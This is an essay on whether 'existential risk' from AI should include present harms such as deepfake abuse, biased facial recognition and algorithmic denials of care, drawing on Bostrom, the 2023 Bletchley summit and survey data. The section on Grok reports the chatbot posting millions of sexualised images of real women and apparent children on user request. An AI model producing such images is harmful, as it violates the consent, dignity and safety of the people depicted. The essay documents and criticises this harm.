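# Should "existential risk" from AI include deepfake abuse and other present harms?

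## What existential risk means, and how the word was challenged in 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), as researchers use the term, is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's future potential. AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing harm from AI, and people disagree about which harms it should cover. The two terms became entangled around the first global AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first afternoon, Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, gave a speech at the US Embassy in London. She asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of a real person.

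### What Harris said

According to the White House transcript, Harris began with cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She called them profound and asked for global action. Then she turned to threats that already cause harm and "which, to many people, also feel existential".

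She asked whether AI harms were not existential for the people and institutions they affected: an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose people cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-made disinformation. She concluded that AI safety should be defined to include the full spectrum of AI risk, and that governments must address threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable as well as threats to humanity as a whole.

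Harris's only outright assertion about the present harms was that they *feel* existential to many people. She suggested that they *are* existential only through rhetorical questions, each about a particular sufferer: him, her, his family, democracy. Her conclusion was about AI safety, and she did not propose a new definition of existential risk in the speech.

Her staff presented the speech in the same way. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) reproduces a White House background briefing that the pool reporter circulated that day. In it, an unnamed official explained that Harris often asks "existential to whom?", and that her point is that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity while present harms "can feel existential to individuals". The official presented this as part of defining AI safety. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action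 on "full spectrum"* (2023) likewise describes a call for a broader definition of AI safety.

The next day, Harris (2023) went further in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*. She recalled her speech as having been about existential threats and how to "define them not only by what they may be but who they may harm". She added that the definition of an existential threat "may differ depending on who is involved". She presented this as a summary of the previous day's speech, but she was now talking about defining existential threats rather than AI safety. These were spoken remarks, in a sentence she didn't quite finish, so it would be unwise to read too much into them. Still, when a reporter then said she had called disinformation an existential threat to democracy, she did not dispute the description.

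One claim, about policy, is that AI safety work should cover present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause or make easier. The other, about the word, is that "existential" should cover them too. The narrow meaning of "existential" covers only threats to humanity as a whole, while the broad meaning also covers threats that can destroy one person's life, a community or an institution.

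A person can accept either claim without the other. They can want deepfake abuse on the agenda of every AI safety body and still think "existential" is the wrong word for it. It is odder, but still coherent, to grant that the threat is existential for the woman and leave it to the police and the family courts because AI safety bodies have no special competence in coercion.

### The research definition

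The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the narrow meaning two decades before the summit. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope, meaning how many people are at risk, and their intensity, meaning how badly each of them would fare. (He treated probability as a third dimension, which can be laid over the other two.) Three sizes of scope and two grades of intensity give six boxes, which he filled with examples:

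| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it. A terminal harm either annihilates its targets or permanently cripples them, taking away most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

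The top right-hand box bears more directly on Harris's questions than the better-known bottom right-hand one. Bostrom's examples of a personal terminal outcome are death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime prison sentence. The elderly man who dies because he lost his health plan belongs there, and so does the young father if he never gets out of prison. Harris's phrase "existential for him" is close in meaning to what Bostrom had called terminal with personal scope. They agree that an individual life can suffer this kind of ruin, but disagree about whether "existential" should depend on intensity alone or on both intensity and scope.

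Bostrom revised the definition and the grid in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new definition covers any risk that could cause the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy "its potential for desirable future development". The new grid has three grades of severity. People barely notice an imperceptible harm; an endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life; a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Scope rises from personal to local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and then pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Only risks that are at least crushing and at least pan-generational count as existential.

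A deepfake threat against one woman belongs in the bottom row of this revised grid, which covers personal scope. Its column depends on how severely it harms her. In Bostrom's terms, the harm is "endurable" if it is serious but her life goes on, and "crushing" if it causes her death or a drastic, permanent loss.

Counting all the victims together raises the scope from personal to local, since Bostrom's local category includes harm to a distinct group as well as to a region. But severity then means severity for the group, and a group can suffer gravely without being crushed. Whether the victims are counted separately or together, the threat is far from the existential corner of Bostrom's grid. Harm to one person is four rows away in scope, however severe it is for that person.

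*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that the grid's scope axis mixes how far a harm spreads (personal, local, global) with how long it lasts (trans-generational). This matters slightly for deepfakes, because images may circulate for the rest of a victim's life without affecting later generations.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the harsher complaint that under this classification genocide is by definition not an existential risk, because its scope is only local. That reading of the grid is correct. Bostrom made himself more open to the criticism by writing that even the worst disasters of the past, seen from the perspective of humankind as a whole, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". But he also wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor,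 and that a conventional world war would be a terminal risk for many individuals even though humanity could recover from it.

Bostrom gives existential risk special weight because of the number of future lives a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes at least 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save at least 100 million lives in expectation.

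The sum assumes, as Bostrom openly states, that the value of lives adds up and that it does not matter when the lives occur or whether the people already exist. He called the resulting priority on avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb at best. But for readers who accept the assumptions, calling a risk "existential" implies that it takes priority over any harm to one person, and the dispute over the word is partly about that priority.

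### Short of extinction, and short of existential

In everyday political use, "existential" came to mean "might kill everyone", but the research definition is wider. Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential risk in Bostrom's 2013 paper. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a dismally flawed way that nobody can fix, or reaches it in good shape and then permanently ruins its prospects.

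Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, uses a simpler scheme. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted from his 2020 book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He adds that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals, the environment or whatever might succeed our species. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) names three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but locked into a terrible form.

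Harris's fourth example therefore differs from the other three. If AI-made disinformation permanently destroyed democracy everywhere, the result might well be a dystopia of the kind Ord describes, which would be existential in the narrow sense. The failure of democracy in one country would not qualify, nor would a worldwide tyranny that later fell; Bostrom places "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential corner of his grid. A single case of blackmail or false imprisonment, however cruel, could not determine the fate of humanity in a similar way.

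The narrow meaning does not have a perfectly sharp boundary either. Bostrom concedes that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion", because somebody has to judge which futures are dismally flawed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) observed that risk managers increasingly appeal to the notion although it is not completely clear what it amounts to. She compared possible definitions, such as one based on the value humanity can expect to lose and one based on the potential it loses. Defenders of the narrow meaning therefore cannot claim that the term was free of value judgments until newcomers added them. But these disputes concern humanity's future, and a wide range of answers to them would still exclude a harm confined to one person.

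The definition also excludes much that people casually call existential, quite possibly including the two threats Harris opened with. A bioweapon that endangers millions is a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. Eight million deaths would be horrific, but they would be about one in a thousand of the people alive in 2023, and humanity would recover. For the same reason, Bostrom denied in his 2002 paper that a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be an existential risk.

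The philosopher Derek Parfit had made the point in a passage that Bostrom quotes, which compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends all future history.

An engineered pathogen could be existential if it killed everyone or caused a collapse without recovery, and Bostrom lists one among his extinction scenarios. A cyberattack would need a longer chain of consequences. Harris said that such threats "could endanger the very existence of humanity", which is the right test, but endangering millions does not by itself meet it. People in government were already using the word loosely before she applied it to a deepfake. The official in the background briefing remarked that people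 often refer to catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons as existential.

### How extinction reached the summit

On 30 May 2023, five months before the summit, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like the effort against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times counted more than 350 names. The statement uses the word "extinction", not "existential", but for a general audience the two words now meant much the same. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) told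 the newspaper's readers that the technology might one day pose "an existential threat to humanity".

The organisers acknowledged present harms. In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explained that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the negative impacts that people already feel. But the sentence that the signatories signed, which was the part that circulated widely, included none of this.

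Within months, British Prime Minister Sunak (2023) quoted it word for word in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October. But he added that people need not lose sleep over this risk now, and that some experts think it will never happen. He also discussed fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse, and promised that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

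The summit itself had a narrower brief, but its scope paper, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety as broadly as Harris asked. The definition includes deepfake threats because it covers the prevention and mitigation of physical, psychological and economic harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to individuals, nations or the whole world.

But the government then limited the agenda mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and within that to two dangers: misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to existing international forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. So the British and US governments agreed on paper about what AI safety is, but differed over what a two-day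 summit on it should cover.

On 30 October, before the summit opened, more than 100 civil society organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO also signed it. The signatories wrote that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, which were built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. The text appears in Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

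The letter contrasts this with harms felt "in the here and now". Its examples include workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance that it calls authoritarian, and police use of discredited predictive tools. Deepfake abuse is not among them.

The signatories also complained that the involvement of civil society was selective and limited. The government had planned for around 100 participants. Most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit met at the British Library instead, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The debrief describes Harris's speech as a more diplomatic version of the same criticism.

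In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already criticized the AI Safety Summit's vocabulary. He called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that shields existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

The agenda was perhaps less narrow in practice than the letter had warned. According to CSIS, bias, job losses and disinformation came up at Bletchley as part of a discussion of how AI spreads through society. Four British academies asked afterwards, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), for systems to deal with both the immediate impacts and the longer-term existential concerns.

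The open letter argued that policy should address present harms, but it did not dispute the meaning of "existential risks", which it put in quotation marks. Its signatories wanted the summit to deal with dismissals and surveillance because they said making AI "truly safe" requires it, and they argued that success there would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Two days later, Harris made much the same demand, but she also argued that the word "existential" should cover present harms.

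### Four positions

Some people accept both of her claims and consider a threat existential for whoever faces it if it can destroy a person's life, a community or an institution. Others would keep the word for extinction and irreversible catastrophe, because a term that covers every grave harm no longer distinguishes the losses from which humanity could never recover. Those who warn of accumulative existential risk keep the narrow meaning but argue that many smaller harms can interact and weaken society until it collapses irreversibly. Still others want AI safety to cover all serious harms, including deepfake abuse, but see no need to call them existential.

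## Deepfake abuse, coercion and discrimination: the evidence of harm

People who disagree about the word "existential" can still agree about how common these harms are and what they do to their victims. Researchers have run large surveys of adults and children about deepfake abuse, counted the tools that people download, and analysed the images that the chatbot Grok posted around New Year 2026. None of this measures exactly the harm Harris described, an abusive partner threatening a woman with explicit deepfakes.

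### Adults

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the widest survey of adults. In mid-2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. It asked whether, since they turned 18, anyone had taken or shared a nude or sexual image of them without permission, created one by digital alteration, stolen one, or threatened to share one. Of those surveyed, 22.6 per cent reported at least one of these.

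On the item closest to deepfakes, 8 per cent of respondents said someone had digitally altered images of their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way. That wording covers crude montages made by hand as well as anything made with AI, so the figure should not be read as the share of adults who are deepfake victims.

The figure is much lower when researchers use the word "deepfake". Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Umbach in which 1.2 per cent of people said that someone had created deepfake nude or sexual images of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, gives 2.2 per cent for what appears to be the same ten-country survey. The difference may come from whether the figure covers only the making of an image or also sharing and threats. Estimates for adults in 2023 therefore range from about 1 to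 8 per cent, depending mostly on how researchers ask the question.

Even that range comes from fieldwork more than three years old, and the tools have become much easier to use since. People can also report only what they know about, so a woman whose picture circulated without her knowledge would have answered "no" to YouGov. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a Telegram room with more than 220,000 participants that was involved in deepfake sexual exploitation, and notes that such abuse no longer requires contact with the victim or even her awareness.

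More men (9.4 per cent) than women (6.6 per cent) told Umbach and colleagues that someone had altered or created a sexual image of them, yet almost all the sexual deepfakes that researchers find online are of women. Part of the explanation may be that a survey of this kind counts every incident alike, whether it is a joke among friends or a campaign of blackmail. Across all five kinds of abuse, men more often said that they were fine with what had happened or found it funny, and women more often reported fear, humiliation and depression. Prevalence alone is therefore a poor measure of how much people suffered.

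### Children and teenagers

Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6 per cent of the 13- to 17-year-olds said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them, and 10 per cent said they personally knew a victim. Banerji (2025) reports in Education Week that 1 in 8 knew a victim, but that figure is for the whole sample.

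The share who know a victim is less useful, because one incident at a large school can lead hundreds of pupils to answer "yes". It measures how far news of the abuse travels more than how many children suffer it.

UNICEF's statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives the largest total, reporting that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was 1 child in 25.

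The word "disclosed" is misleading, because the 1.2 million figure is an estimate based on surveys. UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos ran nationally representative household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. UNICEF then scaled up the national rates, using population figures and estimates of how many children are online. This method is normal, but it relies on small numbers of children, since one in 25 is only about 40 in a sample of 1,000. If the sample were purely random, the margin of error would be a little over one percentage point either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 5 per cent.

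The results also represent only children who use the internet, a limit noted in UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation*, a statement on a wider part of the same research project. The American and international figures should not be used to rank countries, because UNICEF asked about the past year, while Thorn's published figure is not limited to any period.

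Still, these surveys are better evidence about deepfakes than the adult survey. They are more recent, and the questions are about AI-made or manipulated sexual images of the respondents themselves. In the worst-affected countries, this happened to several per cent of teenagers in a single year, which makes it a very common form of sexual abuse.

### Two different 96 per cents

Other researchers have counted tools instead of victims. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 model variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models. Each variant is an ordinary image generator adapted to depict one identifiable person. Together they were downloaded almost 15 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

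The study's best-known finding, that 96 per cent of deepfake models target women, comes from a second analysis, not from those 34,439 variants. Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled about 15,000 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and another site, Hugging Face. They judged just over 2,000 of these to be deepfake models, and 96 per cent of those depicted women, going by the names. The first analysis showed a similar pattern. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. In a separate dataset, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counts 33,804 add-ons that replicate identifiable people, close to the 34,439 variants in the first analysis.

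Download counts do not show how many images were made or how many people were harmed, since one person may download a model and never use it and another may produce thousands of pictures with it. For ethical reasons, the Oxford team made no images, so they had to infer sexual purpose from labels. Creators had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude". The true share of models with a sexual purpose is probably higher, because Civitai forbids suggestive depictions of real people, which gives creators a good reason not to disclose what a model is for. Most of the people in the top 100 were actresses and musicians, but at least one person elsewhere in the set had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers and was closer to a private individual than a celebrity.

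A different and much older claim is that 96 per cent of all deepfakes are pornographic. It comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019. Of these, 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, which makes 14,056 pornographic videos, or 96 per cent of the total.

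The figure depends heavily on where Ajder and colleagues looked. They found the dedicated sites by searching for deepfake pornography and following links from forums. For other deepfakes they relied mainly on YouTube channels that specialised in them, because a plain keyword search mostly brought up videos *about* deepfakes. They left out Reddit and used only sources from the English-speaking internet. They would probably have missed a one-off non-pornographic deepfake on an ordinary YouTube channel.

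More importantly, the count covers only videos and predates the image generators that became widely available in 2022. It leaves out the synthetic still images, cloned voices and AI-made advertisements now widespread online. The victims also differed from the woman Harris was talking about, whose abuser knows her. Every person in the videos on the five largest sites was a woman, and 99 per cent of them worked in entertainment.

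The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still repeats the 96 per cent figure in the present tense. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites a later count by the company Home Security Heroes, which put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 98 per cent in 2023. It is safer to say that sexual deepfakes online overwhelmingly depict women, which was true in 2019 and again in the Oxford study. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of all synthetic media that is sexual.

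### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on his social network X. In late December 2025, any X user could publicly ask Grok to alter a picture, and it would post the result publicly. According to The Independent, on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photos, which they could use to undress the people in them. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand rose sharply.

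In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. Users asked it to put women and children in bikinis and sexual poses. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok also put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis.

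Women including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, complained publicly. Lawfare describes Musk's response as dismissive. On 8 January (9 January according to The Independent), X restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January it added technical limits on undressing real people and said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. The Times reporters found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. By then several governments had opened investigations.

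On 22 January the Times published its estimate that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Its article also gave the estimate of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online hate, which was about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children. The two teams worked separately:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
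|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Total images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Who counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to pick out images that contained women and another to classify whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by eye. heise online's *Analyses* notes that AI also helped CCDH sort its sample. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

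The gap must come mainly from who and what each team counted, and from the Times's decision to estimate conservatively. The extra two days explain very little of it, since applying CCDH's 65 per cent to the Times total of 4.4 million still gives almost 2.9 million. Sampling error also explains little, because with 20,000 random images the margin of error on 65 per cent is less than one percentage point.

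A third analysis fits this explanation. For the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those people presented as women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 per cent, close to the Times's 41 per cent for women alone. The periods and definitions differ, so the closeness is partly luck, but it suggests that the Times and CCDH were looking at much the same flood of pictures. (The researcher Genevieve Oh arrived at a higher share than any of these, 85 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.)

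CCDH's figure for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. By chance, the sample could easily have contained 80 or 120 such images, which would put the total at about 18,000 or 28,000, and errors in judging age could shift it further. The total would still be large after any plausible correction. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29 per cent were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

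All these totals count sexualised images, which are not necessarily abusive. CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' summary, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Musk's bikini picture of himself would fit CCDH's definition. "Three million deepfake victims" would be wrong, since one woman may appear in hundreds of the images, and "three million non-consensual deepfakes" goes further than the evidence does. Still, it is hard to doubt that a very large share of the images were non-consensual, given what users were asking for and how many of the women objected.

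For scale, Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. Although videos and still images aren't strictly comparable, Grok published far more sexualised images in an average day than the forum hosted videos at its peak, and on a mainstream network where victims' colleagues and relatives might see them. Engadget's list of the public figures CCDH recognised in its sample includes Kamala Harris.

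### What the abuse does to people

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it depicts even when viewers know it is fake. On X, people publicly asked Grok for such pictures and the chatbot posted them under its own name, so viewers could tell they were generated. One woman told it to delete a picture of her immediately because she had never given permission. Someone had made her body into sexual material for strangers, in front of people who knew her, and she could not stop it.

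Labelling an image as AI-made helps against political disinformation but does much less against the harm of sexual deepfakes, because that harm doesn't depend on viewers believing the image is real. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted by Ajder and colleagues, said deepfake sex videos tell people "that their bodies are not their own". If viewers also believe the image is real, that brings further damage, such as the loss of a job or a relationship.

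Coercion depends even less on deception. Sextortion is a threat to share intimate images unless the victim meets a demand, such as to pay, send more pictures, stay in a relationship or keep quiet. Before synthetic images, a person who had never let anyone take such a picture was fairly safe. Now the blackmailer needs only an ordinary photograph, and the victim has to fear how her parents or employer will react, whether or not they believe her denial.

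In a survey by Umbach and colleagues, 14.5 per cent of adults said that someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them. The question did not distinguish real images from fake ones, so the result cannot be used as a figure for deepfake threats, and there is no good figure for Harris's example.

The same survey does support the other half of her example, the abusive partner. Almost half of the victims of image-based abuse said that the perpetrator was a current or former intimate partner. Women were more likely than men to name a current partner (23.6 against 15.2 per cent), and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator also abused them in other ways. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of police investigations into such cases, likewise describes partners and ex-partners as the most common perpetrators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that sexual deepfakes now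 occur in intimate partner abuse, again mostly against women. Sextortion for money, by contrast, is more often committed by strangers, according to research that Umbach and colleagues review.

In their survey, 61.4 per cent of victims named at least one harm, and a third reported damage to their mental health. One American woman wrote that she drank more heavily to suppress the memory. A Polish woman was terrified that more people would see the material. The interview studies that Umbach and colleagues summarise describe the harms in more detail, including post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts, social isolation, constant watchfulness and a lasting inability to trust people.

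But many victims reported no such harm. About three quarters of the explanations from respondents who chose "other" on the question about harms amounted to "no impact". Some of these people said that it didn't matter because the images had never got out. An Australian man described it as a laugh among "army boys". These respondents are a minority of all victims, and the survey offered no separate "no impact" option, so the percentage of victims who were unaffected can't be calculated. Together with the interviews, their answers show that the severity of harm varies widely. In the terms of Bostrom's grid, the harm is barely perceptible in some cases, serious but endurable in many, and may destroy a life in a few.

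The survey figures on harm and most of the interviews cover all image-based abuse, so applying them to deepfakes means assuming that a fake image hurts about as much as a real one. UNICEF asserts this, saying of deepfake abuse that "there is nothing fake about the harm it causes". American teenagers seem to agree. In Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*, 84 per cent call deepfake nudes harmful, most often because of emotional distress and damage to reputation. But these are opinions, mostly from people who have not been victims. The assumption seems reasonable for threats and public humiliation, but a large study directly comparing the harm from fake and real images would be useful.

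Nearly a third of the victims in the ten-country survey had told nobody. Those who did act most often confronted the perpetrator. For every action the survey listed, from going to the police to asking a website to remove the content, more people found it unhelpful than helpful.

Some victims withdraw instead. Citron said that deepfake abuse can make it difficult to stay online, get or keep a job and feel safe, and *Traces of Abuse* also notes that victimisation can change how survivors behave online. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote in 2018, after a deepfake sex video of her had spread, that she had begun to censor herself. When a targeted journalist or politician reports or speaks less, the public loses something too. This matters for any argument that harm to individuals also harms institutions. The evidence here is testimony and expert judgement, which is enough to establish that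 withdrawal happens but not how often.

### A wrongful arrest and a refusal of care

Harris's example of the young father resembles what happened to Robert Williams. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams, who is Black, in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A facial recognition search on a poor-quality still from the shop's security video had brought up his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had not seen the theft had then picked him out of a photo line-up.

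Prosecutors dropped the charge. Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, and the police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The case fits a known pattern of discrimination. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many facial recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. This finding doesn't prove that biased software alone led to Williams's detention, since the police could have checked where he was on the day of the theft and did not. His 30 hours in custody were also much less severe than the lifetime prison sentence that Bostrom gave as an example of personal ruin, although a false match like this one could lead to a conviction if nobody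 caught the mistake.

Gene Lokken's case resembles Harris's example of the elderly man with the faulty algorithm. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022, at the age of 91. His family and that of another patient sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023, about two weeks after Harris's speech. According to their complaint, the insurer stopped paying for Lokken's care at a nursing facility after less than three weeks, against his doctors' judgement, and his family paid for it until he died in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, and that patients who appealed against its refusals won nine times out of ten.

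UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and says it only guides the staff who do. The nine-in-ten figure can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. The families themselves say that only a tiny fraction of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are presumably the most likely to.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families proceed with the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, since its own policy documents said that doctors and clinical staff would make these decisions. The ruling did not settle whether a faulty algorithm or a person had ended Lokken's care, and Harris's example depends on the answer.

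## The case for calling present harms existential

Most people would agree that Detroit police wronged Robert Williams, and that a faulty program should not cost a 91-year-old his nursing care. Calling such harms existential is a further step. The people who take it have mostly done so in speeches, interviews and a popular book, a few sentences at a time. The strongest version of their argument joins these remarks together:

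1. A threat is existential when it endangers the continued existence of something.
2. Some threats can destroy a person's safety, liberty, livelihood or social standing, just as others can destroy a democracy.
3. The narrow meaning counts only threats to the whole species.
4. Whoever defines the word decides whose losses get emergency attention.
5. Therefore the definition should depend on who suffers the harm as well as on what the threat is.

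Ordinary English supports the opening premise. Dictionary.com chose "existential" as its 2019 word of the year and, according to CNN, explained that people often use it when someone's or something's "very existence" is at stake. News On 6's *'Existential' Is Dictionary.com's Word Of the Year* (2019) says the site chose the word because it captures a struggle with the survival, literal and figurative, of "our planet, our loved ones, our ways of life". So Harris did not invent the broad meaning in 2023. But a dictionary only records how people use words, which is often loosely.

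There is a gap between the first two premises. A man who loses his liberty or his livelihood still exists, so it isn't obvious that the threat endangered anything's existence. The best answer is that it endangered the life he had, with its job, relationships, reputation and plans. People already talk about democracies this way. When a democracy falls, a way of governing ends, though the country and nearly all its citizens are still there.

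Under the research definition, humanity can also survive an existential catastrophe, since the definition includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. If humanity can survive an existential catastrophe, it is hard to see why a person could not survive a personal one. But anyone who uses this reasoning should also require that the person's loss be permanent and drastic.

### Existential to whom?

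The premise about emergency attention was already in dispute six months before Harris's speech. In May 2023, after leaving Google to warn about AI, Geoffrey Hinton said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher Google had fired in 2020, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She found it stunning that anyone would deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were existential, and she took Hinton to be saying "Those aren't existential to me."

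Whittaker expanded on this in a Slate interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that if governments wait to act until a threat includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", they imply that threats that affect only other people don't matter.

This is a weak guess about Hinton's motives, because extinction would kill the poor along with the rich, and a person can fear it for everyone's sake. It is stronger as an observation about the definition, since the narrow meaning excludes even the ruin of a whole disadvantaged group. It also excludes the ruin of a billionaire, but billionaires have lawyers and money to fall back on, and they rarely need a government to treat their troubles as an emergency.

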